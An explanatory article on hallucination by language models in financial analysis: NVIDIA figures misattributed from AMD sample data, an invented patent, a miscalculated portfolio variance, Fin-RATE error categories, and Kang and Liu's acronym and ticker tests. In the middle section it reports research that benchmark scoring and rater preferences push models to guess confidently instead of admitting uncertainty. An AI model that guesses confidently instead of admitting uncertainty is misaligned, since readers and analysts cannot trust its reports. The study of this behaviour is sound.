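# Factual and logical hallucination in financial analysis by language models

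## Language models in financial analysis and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting which words come next. Banks, fund managers and research firms use them to analyze companies. Much of what the models write is correct, but they state errors just as confidently, so readers cannot identify the errors by tone.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype, built at San José State University, that answers questions about public companies. On November 6, 2026, the researchers asked it an ordinary analyst's question, "How did NVIDIA's revenue and margins change last quarter?" The prototype replied that revenue had increased significantly, to $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter and 31.5% from a year earlier. It did not address margins. The reply cited its sources by number and passed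 the prototype's automatic check on the first attempt. But the figures came from a file of sample data about AMD, a rival chipmaker. An unfinished part of the software had loaded the file, and the language model presented its figures as NVIDIA's, although the accompanying chart was labeled "SAMPLE DATA".

The prototype runs on a small model and the fault began in its data feed, so the case does not show how often a bank's system would fail, but it illustrates the error well. Researchers call fluent model output a hallucination when it is false, is not supported by its source, or does not follow from its premises. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), writing at the Canadian bank CIBC, use a similar definition in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* and also include internal inconsistency. The premises matter in finance because a model can start from correct figures and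 draw a conclusion they do not support, which makes the hallucination logical rather than factual.

### The work models do

Most of the work starts from company documents. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report (10-K) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. For example, NVIDIA's full-year revenue appears in its 10-K, and its first-quarter revenue in a 10-Q. Even a 10-Q can run to 60 or 100 pages. Price databases identify companies by ticker symbol, the short code under which a share trades, such as NVDA for NVIDIA or GOOGL for Alphabet.

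*Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (Lopez-Lira, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) groups text tasks into classification (is this news item good or bad for the company?), extraction of names and figures, summarizing, and question answering. It also surveys uses in trading and risk modeling. Commercial products have since begun to produce complete pieces of an analyst's work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a product, shaped with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, that drafts research notes, valuation models and pitchbooks and links each figure to the table or passage it came from. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* offers ten templates for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. One agent reads earnings-call transcripts and filings, updates the firm's financial model and flags anything relevant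 to the investment case. Anthropic expects users to review and approve the work before it reaches a client.

Some systems make trading decisions themselves. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies, and in 80 of them a system produced orders, position changes or portfolio weights that the researchers tested against a historical, simulated or live market. In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that large US banks were giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. It is less clear how widely firms use such systems. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed capital-markets firms have generative AI in production.

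### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that come next in that text. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pesaranghader and Li illustrate this with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where a model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1.

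Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the options, measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is about 0.90 here and would fall to about 0.4 if one word had a probability of 0.9. High entropy often accompanies hallucination, so it is a useful warning. Low entropy is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong figure and produce it every time. The probabilities describe what text usually looks like, not whether the central bank will raise rates.

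A model's training data also end at a certain date, called the training cutoff, and the model has to get any later information another way. Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, the small open model in their prototype, for current share prices without giving it any data. It gave $3,400 for Amazon when the actual price was $254.21. The figure matches prices from before Amazon split its stock, but nothing in the answer marked it as old. Test writers use the cutoff deliberately. For the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), experts from banks, hedge funds and startups wrote 537 research questions, focusing on documents from 2024 or later because most models' training had ended by then.

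### Why a model guesses

None of this explains why a model that lacks a fact doesn't just answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, give the best-developed answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

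Their argument has a part about training and a part about scoring. For the first, imagine a test in which the model must sort statements into valid ones and errors, half of each. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is tied to its rate of failing the test:

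error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the probability a model assigns to a group of statements and their actual share of the text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. So where nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from false ones, a model that has learned the language well will generate errors, even if every sentence it trained on was correct.

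Under the more specific result for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the share of wrong answers should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday isn't at risk because it appears many times. A small company's revenue for one quarter seems closer to an obscure birthday, but it isn't fully arbitrary because the previous quarter's figure narrows the range. That probably makes a wrong guess harder to spot.

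The second part concerns what happens when developers later refine the model and compare it with rivals on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a growth rate, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so tuning the model for a higher score encourages it to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

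They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the 30% guess now loses six on average.

The mathematics of the first part is sound under its assumptions. The second part argues from incentives, based on a count of benchmarks, and does not show how much guessing would stop if the scoring changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds another possible cause. Developers refine models using the preferences of human raters, who often like a confident, fluent answer better than a hedged one, so the model learns to give confident, fluent answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses these explanations along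 with a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. I think the two are compatible in substance, because the proof requires a match on every input, while the reply lets the program decline to answer.

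More encouragingly, the same review cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a usable signal of uncertainty often exists inside the model even when the answer does not express it.

### Getting the missing fact to the model

Zero-shot prompting, the simplest way to use a model, gives it only the task, such as "What does EBITDA stand for?" Few-shot prompting adds some solved examples before the question, such as three other financial abbreviations with their expansions. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they do not contain the answer, so they cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

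In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and places the relevant passages in the model's prompt. For a question about how export limits affect NVIDIA, for example, it fetches paragraphs from the company's latest 10-K. The program must select passages because filings are long. The four main sections that Rajpurohit and colleagues extracted from AMD's 10-K came to 234,195 characters, or roughly 58,000 tokens, which is more than Mistral-7B can process at once.

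A stored document is no use for a figure that changes by the minute. The model can instead use a tool call, which is a request it writes and another program runs, such as a lookup of the latest price for AMZN. When Rajpurohit and colleagues put live quotes into the prompt, the model that had given Amazon's price as $3,400 copied all ten test prices exactly.

Fine-tuning a model for finance can make it invent figures more often. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller, specialized set of texts, such as a thousand summaries in the style of earnings reports. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) asked a base model, Mistral-7B, and a finance-tuned version of it to summarize 120 passages that contained no sums of money. The base model included an invented sum in 0.8% of its summaries, and the finance-tuned model did so in 96.7%.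 The phrase "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of all the finance-tuned model's summaries, whatever the company, because the model had learned that financial summaries contain figures like that. The study used one small model and about a thousand mostly stylistic training examples, so these rates do not apply to every finance-tuned model, but the mechanism is a clearer case of the same guessing problem.

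### Conflict with the document and conflict with the world

When a prompt contains a document, an answer can contradict the document or the facts outside it. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt. In a plain example from Li and Liu, the source text reports growth of 142%, but their finance-tuned models give figures between 11% and 14%. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, includes a less obvious example in which a model comparing two companies credited Cadiz with the other company's improving liquidity, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened.

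An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the world outside the prompt. Amazon at $3,400 is one, since the prompt contained no price to contradict.

A reader can catch an intrinsic error using only the document, so these errors are easy to test for in bulk. *FAITH* (2025), for example, generates its questions from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, which already contain the correct values. Catching an extrinsic error requires a second source. The figures in the NVIDIA answer agreed with the notes in the model's prompt, and a reader could have found that they were wrong only by checking NVIDIA's own accounts.

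Researchers differ on how broadly they define hallucination. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) counts any statement that no supplied input or known reference supports, including claims that nobody can show to be false, such as a remark that a company's customers are losing patience. Li and Liu apply a still stricter standard and count any value that cannot be traced to the input, even a correct revenue figure recalled from training.

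Automatic scoring also introduces errors. On real 10-K excerpts that contained sums of money, Li and Liu's detector flagged 35% of the base model's summaries for invented amounts. They attribute this to the detector reacting to the currency format of figures that the model had copied correctly.

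## How factual and logical hallucinations differ

A reader can check a factual claim, such as that Amazon trades at $3,400, by looking up the price. Finding a logical error requires checking the reasoning. Suppose a model writes: "Every company that defaulted last year had debt above five times earnings. This company has debt above five times earnings, so it will default." Both premises may be true, so looking them up would not reveal the mistake. The conclusion does not follow because the first premise does not rule out other companies that had the same level of debt and did not default.

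A factual hallucination is a claim about a fact, such as a name, figure or event, that is false or absent from the source. A logical hallucination is an invalid step from premises to conclusion, which can occur even when every premise is true. Readers can catch the first by looking up the fact and the second by redoing the step.

### An invented patent and a miscalculated portfolio

Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate each type with an example. In the first, a user asks whether Morgan Stanley holds any blockchain-related patents. The model says yes and cites a patent the bank does not have, U.S. Patent No. 10,987,654, supposedly granted in August 2023 for ledger networks for high-frequency trading. It adds a quotation about the technology, which it attributes to the bank's investor report for the second quarter of 2024.

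To check this answer, a reader has to search the patent register for the number and the investor report for the quotation, since the answer contains no reasoning to redo. Neither search settles whether the opening "yes" is correct, because the bank could hold another blockchain patent. Checking even this short answer therefore takes several lookups.

The second example asks for the variance of a portfolio split equally between two assets. Variance measures how widely returns swing, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the swing in the same units as the returns. The assets have variances of 0.04 and 0.09, or standard deviations of 20% and 30%, and a correlation of 0.5, which means that they tend to move together but not in lockstep. With weights w, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, the formula is:

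portfolio variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

The three terms come to 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.015. They add up to 0.0475, a standard deviation of about 21.8%.

The model gets the first two terms right. For the third it writes 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.09, which uses variances instead of standard deviations and omits a factor of one half. With these numbers, the term is 0.0018 and the total is 0.0343, but the model reports a total of 0.0625, a standard deviation of 25%.

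Correcting only the addition would give a variance of 0.0343 and a standard deviation of 18.5%, which is about as far below the true figure as 25% is above it. The 25% is also the average of 20% and 30%, which would be the right answer if the two assets were perfectly correlated, so that splitting the money between them did not reduce risk. It is unclear whether the model took that average, but it did not get 25% from the formula it wrote down.

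All the inputs were correct, so looking them up would not have revealed the errors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues classify this example as "mathematical reasoning" and use the word "hallucination" only for the patent example. But they also describe logical hallucinations as flawed deductive reasoning, and a wrong formula followed by a wrong sum seems to me to fit that description.

### Where the two terms come from

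Lopez-Lira and colleagues credit the division of hallucinations into factual and logical types to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, usually cited as 2023). That survey divides them into intrinsic and extrinsic types, not factual and logical ones. It also separates faithfulness, or consistency with the source, from factuality, or agreement with the world. A summary that repeats an error from the newspaper article it summarizes is faithful but not factual.

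Ji and colleagues use "factual hallucination" in almost the opposite sense, to mean content that is true but missing from the source, such as the correct location of a company's headquarters added to a summary of its earnings. They note that such additions can be helpful. They have no category called logical hallucination. Their closest remark is that inference, calculation and comparison are difficult when turning tables into text and cause hallucinations more easily.

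The finance survey also appears to have swapped two citations. It credits Saparov and colleagues, whose 2023 paper is about deductive reasoning, with the tests on financial abbreviations, terms and prices, and it cites Kang and Liu, who ran those tests, for the point about deduction.

A logical category appeared soon after Ji and colleagues' survey. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), Huang et al. split faithfulness failures into failures to follow the instruction, conflicts with the supplied context, and logical inconsistency within the response. Logical inconsistency is narrower than the category of invalid steps. It covers the portfolio answer, since the stated total contradicts the stated formula. It would not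 clearly cover an answer that used the same wrong formula but added correctly, because that answer would be consistent throughout.

The distinction between factual and logical hallucinations has not become standard. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) names two widely accepted distinctions, intrinsic versus extrinsic and factuality versus faithfulness. These older categories also overlap, whereas looking up a fact and redoing the reasoning are separate checks. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as any output inconsistent with its input, whether or not it is true, and a factuality hallucination as any false claim, whatever the input, so a wrong revenue figure in a summary is often both.

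Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, make the most explicit attempt to fit logical errors into this older scheme. They built a program that detects hallucinations from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and needed test data covering both kinds of error. They define a factual hallucination as one that contradicts established reality, even when the prompt contains the correct information. In a logical hallucination, the model identifies the premises correctly but draws an inference the task's rules do not allow.

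They argue that this is a failure of faithfulness because an invalid step has the same structure as an unfaithful summary. The summary makes a claim that its document does not support. A mathematics problem may have no document, but it has premises and rules of inference, which are just as much "given" as a retrieved passage, and an invalid step makes a claim that these do not support. The argument explains why the portfolio answer belongs in the same family as an invented sentence in a summary, but it uses the word "source" very loosely, since nobody wrote the rules of algebra into the prompt.

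### Testing deduction on its own

When a model reaches a wrong conclusion in finance, it is usually unclear whether it lacked a fact or reasoned badly. PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 test by Saparov and colleagues, removes most of that doubt. A program generates premises about a small artificial world, and the model must prove a conclusion from them. Each problem comes with a correct proof. Remembered facts about the real world are little use, so a failed proof is fairly clear evidence of a logical error.

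The problems use six rules of deduction. The simplest goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". For example, if a company's breach of its loan terms lets the bank demand repayment, and the company has breached them, the bank can demand repayment. Three more rules join statements with "and" or "or", or take an "and" statement apart. The remaining two are harder because the model has to suppose something temporarily. In proof by cases, it supposes first that rates rise, then that they fall, and shows that the conclusion holds either way. In proof by contradiction, it assumes the opposite of the conclusion and shows that this leads to an impossibility.

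Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, gave these problems to small open models, with worked examples in the prompt. Success depended on model size, and the size at which it improved varied by rule. It improved between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for proof by cases, and between 1.5 and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction. They then trained six of the smallest models on problems of this type, and those models improved markedly on the four simpler rules, even with no examples in the prompt.

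The models in the study all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, so the thresholds don't indicate how often a current commercial model reasons badly. They do show that a model can fail at inference even when it is given every premise, and that more practice at inference can help even if it adds no facts about the world.

### Hard cases

Lookup and redoing separate the patent from the portfolio easily. Financial work produces less convenient errors.

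Suppose a model is asked for a net profit margin. It correctly divides profit by revenue, but it takes operating profit from a neighboring row and calls it net profit. The error is factual, even though it leads to a wrong ratio, because the statement "net profit was $12 billion" is false, as a quick check of the accounts would show. *Fin-RATE*, the benchmark built on SEC filings, makes the same distinction by classifying an error as faulty computation only when the model started from the correct values.

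A misremembered formula is harder to classify, because it can be caught both by checking a textbook and by redoing the calculation correctly. It makes more sense to call it a logical hallucination, since the formula is the rule that takes the model from inputs to result, and a wrong rule makes the step invalid whatever the inputs are. The error comes from missing knowledge if the model also gets the formula wrong when asked for it alone, and from misapplication if the model states the formula correctly but departs from it in the calculation.

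When a model uses a true figure from the wrong year, whether the error is factual or logical depends on what the model claimed. In one Fin-RATE case, a model tracking revenue by region recalled the right values, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, so it reported a fall as a rise. This error is factual because the model gave each figure a false date, which a lookup can reveal. If a model instead correctly reports revenue of $36 billion for 2025 and $10 billion for the first quarter of 2026, then concludes that revenue has collapsed, the error is logical because the model compared three months with twelve.

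Often the model answers a question about 2022 with only "65%", a genuine figure that doesn't match the question, and shows no working. It may have misread the column heading or picked the wrong period. The error is probably better labelled logical than factual because the figure itself is genuine, but this is a convention, and other researchers may classify the same answer differently.

A model can reach a right answer through an invalid step. If a fund gains 10% in one year and nothing in the next, adding the two returns gives the correct total of 10%. Adding is still the wrong method. If the fund gains 10% in both years, adding gives 20%, but the true total is 21% because the second gain compounds on the first. A reviewer who only compared the answer with the fund's published return would miss the error in the first case, but would find it by redoing the step. Lopez-Lira and colleagues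 point to CHAMP, a 2024 set of mathematics problems on which the leading models of the time often reached correct answers through flawed steps, which would get full credit on a test that marks only the final answer.

### The finer categories in Fin-RATE

Fin-RATE replaces the two types with 13 categories, which its researchers drew up after reading many wrong answers. Three cover retrieval failures, in which the program never found the key passage, ranked it too low, or buried it among misleading ones. These three describe where an error began, so the resulting hallucination can be of either type. The table sorts most of the remaining categories, including some subtypes, by the check that would find them.

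| Category in *Fin-RATE* | What the model does | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric or categorical hallucination | Invents a number, rating or year | Lookup |
| Entity attribute hallucination | Invents a company's policy, strategy or condition | Lookup |
| Units and scales | Confuses units, currencies, or ratios with absolute values | Usually lookup |
| Time mismatch | Uses the wrong year or quarter | Either, depending on the claim |
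| Comparative or trend hallucination | Asserts a ranking or trend without enough evidence | Often both |
| Computation logic | Applies the wrong formula or arithmetic to correct values | Redoing the step |
| Excessive inference | Concludes more than the facts warrant | Redoing the step |
| Contradicts evidence | Contradicts its own earlier statements | Redoing the step |
| Metric misidentification | Answers about a different measure | Neither: reread the question |

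The last row shows an error that the two-way scheme doesn't cover. If an analyst asks about operating margin and the model gives the correct gross margin, labeled as such, every fact is true and every step is valid. The answer is useless for the analyst's question, but it isn't really a hallucination.

Errors of this kind are common. Fin-RATE tested 17 models with the correct passages in the prompt, using 2,500 questions each on single filings, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. On the questions about changes over time, 35.38% of errors came from misunderstanding the question. Typically, the model summarized each year in turn when the question was about the trend. Another 8.43% of errors were invented trends, and 5.03% were wrong periods.

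The 17 models often invented attributes when comparing companies, with 22,885 cases in total. Compared with the single-filing questions, unsupported comparative claims rose by 4,834 cases, and confusion between companies or other entities rose by 3,964. These counts are probably too high, because three language models judged the answers, and an error label counted if at least one judge assigned it to an answer that was not fully correct. One bad answer can therefore be counted under several types of error.

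### Why the type matters for repair

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for the patent error. A program that searches the patent register can put the real records in the prompt, or show that there are none. For the portfolio, the user had already supplied the variances and the correlation, so no input was missing. The model's formula was wrong, and a calculator would have evaluated it to 0.0343 instead of the correct 0.0475. Retrieval could supply the correct formula, but the model would still have to put each number in the right place.

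Fin-RATE gives some idea of how well models answer when the prompt already contains the correct passages. The best result on company comparisons came from GPT-5 with web search, a 2025 model, which answered 43.64% of questions fully correctly, compared with 82.68% for human experts. Of the model's 2,500 answers, 716 contained factual errors or contradictions, and another 683 were sound but incomplete. Some of these failures were factual rather than logical, since models also invented facts that the passages did not support. But a better search program could not have prevented them, because the models already had the correct passages.

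Poor retrieval lowered scores much further. When GPT-5 had to rely on passages that a search program found, its best score on comparisons was 10.8%. That figure comes from a sample of 500 questions that needed no more than five passages each, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is far too large for the sample to explain. Retrieval deserves attention first in such a system, but improving it won't eliminate every error.

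Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that two prompting methods improve logical reasoning but don't fully solve the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work step by step, and tree-of-thoughts prompting has it explore several lines of reasoning. Another method rewords the question in several ways and compares the answers. This can catch an error that depends on the wording, but a model that misremembers the formula will probably misremember it each time.

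### Whether the types blur in practice

The distinction between factual and logical hallucinations is arguably harder to apply than to define. Shapiro and colleagues' example of a logical hallucination contains one error of each type. A user lists a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks how many fruits there are. The model counts the carrot, writes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4, and gets 11. The sum is 10, and the correct answer, without the carrot, is 9. Shapiro and colleagues call the carrot a classification error and count it as faulty reasoning. But whether a carrot is a fruit is a question of fact, and their definition of a logical hallucination requires correctly identified premises.

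Errors in financial analysis can also be both factual and logical. In another Fin-RATE case, the model had to compare a company's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) across two years. It failed to find the balance-sheet values, invented figures and reported the opposite of the true trend. A judge could classify this as a logical error because the comparison is wrong, or as a factual error because the figures are made up.

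The detector in *HALT* offers a different kind of evidence that the line between factual and logical hallucination is blurred. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 responses from chat, summarization, question answering and data-to-text tasks. The training data included no reasoning tasks, but they tested the detector on reasoning as well. Its advantage over a rival detector that reads the text was largest on the reasoning-heavy tasks. This suggests that both types of error leave a similar trace of uncertainty in the model's word probabilities. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers used some reasoning examples when choosing the final version of the detector, and the two types of error could produce similar uncertainty for different reasons.

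The best way to handle these cases is to label individual claims and steps rather than whole answers. In the fruit example, "a carrot is a fruit" is a factual error and "the sum is 11" is a logical one. In the current-ratio example, the invented figures are factual errors. If the comparison follows from those figures, it adds no logical error, and correcting the figures also corrects the false conclusion.

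Fin-RATE also provides some evidence that the rates of the two types can vary separately. On the comparison and tracking questions, finance-tuned models made fewer errors of precision, units and computation than general open models, but hallucinated more than any other group. Much like Li and Liu, the researchers attribute this to training, which taught the models financial terms and number patterns that they also use to fill gaps. The finance-tuned models may have made fewer calculation errors partly because they attempted fewer calculations. About 37% of their answers on comparisons were empty or off-topic, against 24% for the general open models.

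Labeling each step works only when the model shows its steps, and the portfolio answer suggests that the written steps may not be how the model got its result. Changing one thing at a time is a more reliable way to find the fault. An evaluator can first give the model verified inputs and see whether the error remains, then give it the correct formula too. If the answer is still wrong, giving the model more documents is unlikely to fix it.

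## Error rates on financial abbreviations, ticker symbols and terms

Asking a model what an abbreviation stands for is close to a pure test of factual hallucination because the answer takes no calculation and almost no inference. A wrong answer usually means that the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, ran the founding tests of this kind in finance. Developers have long since replaced every model tested, but the results are still worth examining in detail because surveys continue to quote them and later tests have had to deal with the same scoring problems.

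### How the 2023 tests worked

For the acronym test, Kang and Liu drew 192 entries at random from Wikipedia's list of business and finance abbreviations and prompted each model for the full name. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference name as an exact string. For example, they accepted one model's answer that MICR "stands for Magnetic Ink Character Recognition", even though it went on to describe the technology.

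The ticker test used the same rule. The model was given a symbol such as AAPL and had to name the company. Kang and Liu drew 1,215 symbols from three US exchanges but give the total as 1,000 when describing the scoring, though the percentages mean the same either way. The abstract of a workshop version, *Hallucination of Large Language Models in Finance*, lists two remedies, while the full paper tests four. Kang and Liu evidently revised the study, so one of the totals may be left over from another draft.

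The third test asked for explanations of 160 financial terms. Kang and Liu chose terms whose pages had drawn the fewest views in 2021 and 2022, because they wanted obscure concepts. An explanation runs to several sentences and can be partly right, so they scored it with FactScore. A program splits the answer into separate factual statements and checks each one against the term's Wikipedia page:

FactScore = supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

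If an explanation makes ten statements and the page supports eight, it scores 80%. Kang and Liu used GPT-3.5 to check the statements, which cost about $250, more than the $200 they spent getting answers from the OpenAI models.

The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, several of Meta's open Llama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and FinMA-7B, a model tuned for finance. The Llama 2 models came in a plain version, which only continues text, and a "chat" version further trained to follow instructions. Every model picked its most probable token at each step, so the scores do not vary randomly between runs.

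### Scores without any help

| Model | Acronyms correct | Tickers correct | Term statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 90.4%* | 81.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8% | 87.7%* | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 75.0% | 12.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 74.8% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.3% | 24.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.1% | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 40.5% | 14.3% | 46.3% |
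| FinMA-7B | 30.4% | 7.4% | 25.6% |

*Share of the questions that the model answered, not of all questions.

The open models did far worse on tickers than on acronyms. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account that models get rare facts wrong. "IPO" appears in a great many texts, while a small company's ticker may appear in only a handful. Asked about ZVIA, the symbol of the drinks company Zevia, Llama 2 7B answered "Zions Bancorporation", a real bank. The chat version gave a made-up company, "Zvia Food & Beverage, Inc.", apparently built around the letters. The made-up name has the right industry, which would make the error harder for a reader to spot.

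Chat training raised acronym scores by 17 to 25 points, but the ticker score stayed level for the 7B model and fell by half for the 13B model. This would make sense if chat training mostly teaches a model to answer the question asked, which helps it use what it already knows but doesn't teach it about more companies.

The acronym test had only 192 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about five points either way from the choice of questions alone. GPT-4 scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-3.5, which is too small a lead to firmly establish that it was better.

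### Declining to answer

The ticker scores of the two OpenAI models look excellent beside the rest, but they are not comparable. GPT-4 declined 42.3% of the questions and GPT-3.5 declined 56.5%, and Kang and Liu computed accuracy on the remainder. (The caption that gives these rates doesn't name the task. The asterisks on the ticker scores, and a remark in the text that both models declined some ticker questions, leave little doubt.)

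Counting all the questions gives a different picture. GPT-4 answered 57.7% of them and got 90.4% of those right:

- right: 57.7% × 90.4% = 52.2% of all tickers
- wrong: 57.7% × 9.6% = 5.5% of all tickers

GPT-3.5 named 38.1% of all tickers correctly and 5.4% wrongly. GPT-4 named about 52.2% correctly and 5.5% wrongly, and declined to answer for about 42.3%. Llama 2 13B, for which Kang and Liu report no refusals, named 24.2% correctly and 75.8% wrongly.

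GPT-4 knew roughly twice as many tickers as the best open model, rather than nearly four times as many. It also gave a wrong company name about a fourteenth as often. The difference in wrong names matters more to an analyst who reads each answer and looks up the blanks. But a program that needs a company name for every row of a portfolio would have had no name for almost half the rows.

The 52.2% may understate what GPT-4 knew, since it could have declined some questions it would have got right. The 90.4% probably overstates it, because the model presumably declined the more obscure symbols and its accuracy would have dropped if it had attempted them.

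Kang and Liu report that GPT-4, which declined to answer some ticker questions, never did so for acronyms and got 17.5% of them wrong. One possible reason is that a plausible answer is easier to produce for an acronym, whose letters nearly always suggest some phrase, than for a ticker such as ZVIA, which offers fewer clues.

### Faults in the marking

Kang and Liu's main example of a GPT-4 error is arguably a correct answer. Asked about TIF, the model answered "Time in Force". They marked this wrong because the reference answer was "Tax Increment Financing", a way for cities to pay for development out of the extra property tax it is expected to bring in. But time in force is a standard trading term for the instruction that sets how long an order stays open, for example until the end of the day or until the customer cancels it. The question asked only what TIF means "in finance", and on a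 trading desk GPT-4's answer would be right.

Kang and Liu say that "Time in Force" is not the common full name of TIF. That is a fair reason to prefer the other expansion, but not a good reason to call the answer a hallucination, because a hallucination has to be false or unsupported.

Other abbreviations also have more than one meaning. PPI usually means producer price index in the United States, but in Britain many people know it as payment protection insurance. Llama 2 7B chat answered "Personal Protection Insurance", which is wrong under either meaning. But a model that gave the British meaning could also be marked wrong if the test accepts only the American one.

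GPT-4 scored 82.5%, missing about 34 acronyms. Each answer re-marked as correct would add about half a percentage point, so if a quarter of the 34 were legitimate alternatives, the score would rise to about 87%. A single example is not enough to tell how many were legitimate.

Exact matching also marks correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the reference. "Apple Incorporated" fails if the reference is "Apple Inc.", and this probably affects tickers more than acronyms, because company names have so many different endings. Conversely, an answer that contains the right name passes even if the rest of it is wrong. A sentence that expanded MICR correctly but credited the technology to the wrong inventor would count as error-free.

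The acronym scores of 82.5% and 30.4% (FinMA) are impossible with 192 questions worth one mark each. For example, 158 correct answers make 82.3%, and 159 make 82.8%. Either the number of acronyms scored was not 192, or Kang and Liu averaged in some way they do not describe. The discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

Some answers were out of date. GPT-4 gave PERF as the symbol of Perfumania Holdings, a perfume retailer that had already left the stock exchange. The answer is a factual hallucination because it was false when the model gave it, even though the model did not invent the symbol. Exchanges also reassign old symbols, so an outdated answer can point to the wrong company.

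Another weakness of FactScore is that it counts a statement as unsupported when the Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, even if the statement is true. Pages on obscure terms tend to be short, so the scores on this test are probably too low. FactScore also favors vague answers, so a higher score doesn't always reflect more knowledge. When asked to explain "Security Commission", plain Llama 2 7B described a regulator of the Indian market set up in 1987 and listed its functions. The chat version wrote three paragraphs about what such regulators do in general. The country and date in the first answer can each fail the check, while a page about regulators would support most of the second answer.

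### The claim of "at least 10%"

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeat these results in a survey, writing that factual hallucinations affect "at least 10%" of samples on questions about abbreviations, terms and share prices. They give GPT-4, Llama 2 and FinMA as examples. Because of the swapped citation, they credit the results to Saparov and colleagues, but Kang and Liu ran the tests. The survey's reference list includes Kang and Liu's paper twice, as 2023a and 2023b.

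The claim is true of the open models but greatly understates their error rates. The Llama 2 models got between 25% and 50% of acronyms and at least 75% of tickers wrong. FinMA got 70% of acronyms and 93% of tickers wrong.

GPT-4's error rate depends on the task and on whether it is calculated from the answers given or the questions asked. On acronyms it was 17.5%. On tickers it was 9.6% of answers and 5.5% of questions. Kang and Liu's design treats acronyms and tickers as one abbreviation task. On that combined task, GPT-4 gave about 101 wrong answers, which is 11.3% of its 893 answers and 7.2% of the 1,407 questions it was asked.

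The term scores do not convert directly to error rates per sample, because FactScore counts statements rather than samples. About 19% of GPT-4's statements lacked support. If a typical explanation contains ten statements and each independently has a 19% chance of lacking support, 88% of explanations would contain at least one unsupported statement. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower but still well above 10%. When asked for share prices from memory, GPT-4 declined every question, so it invented no prices.

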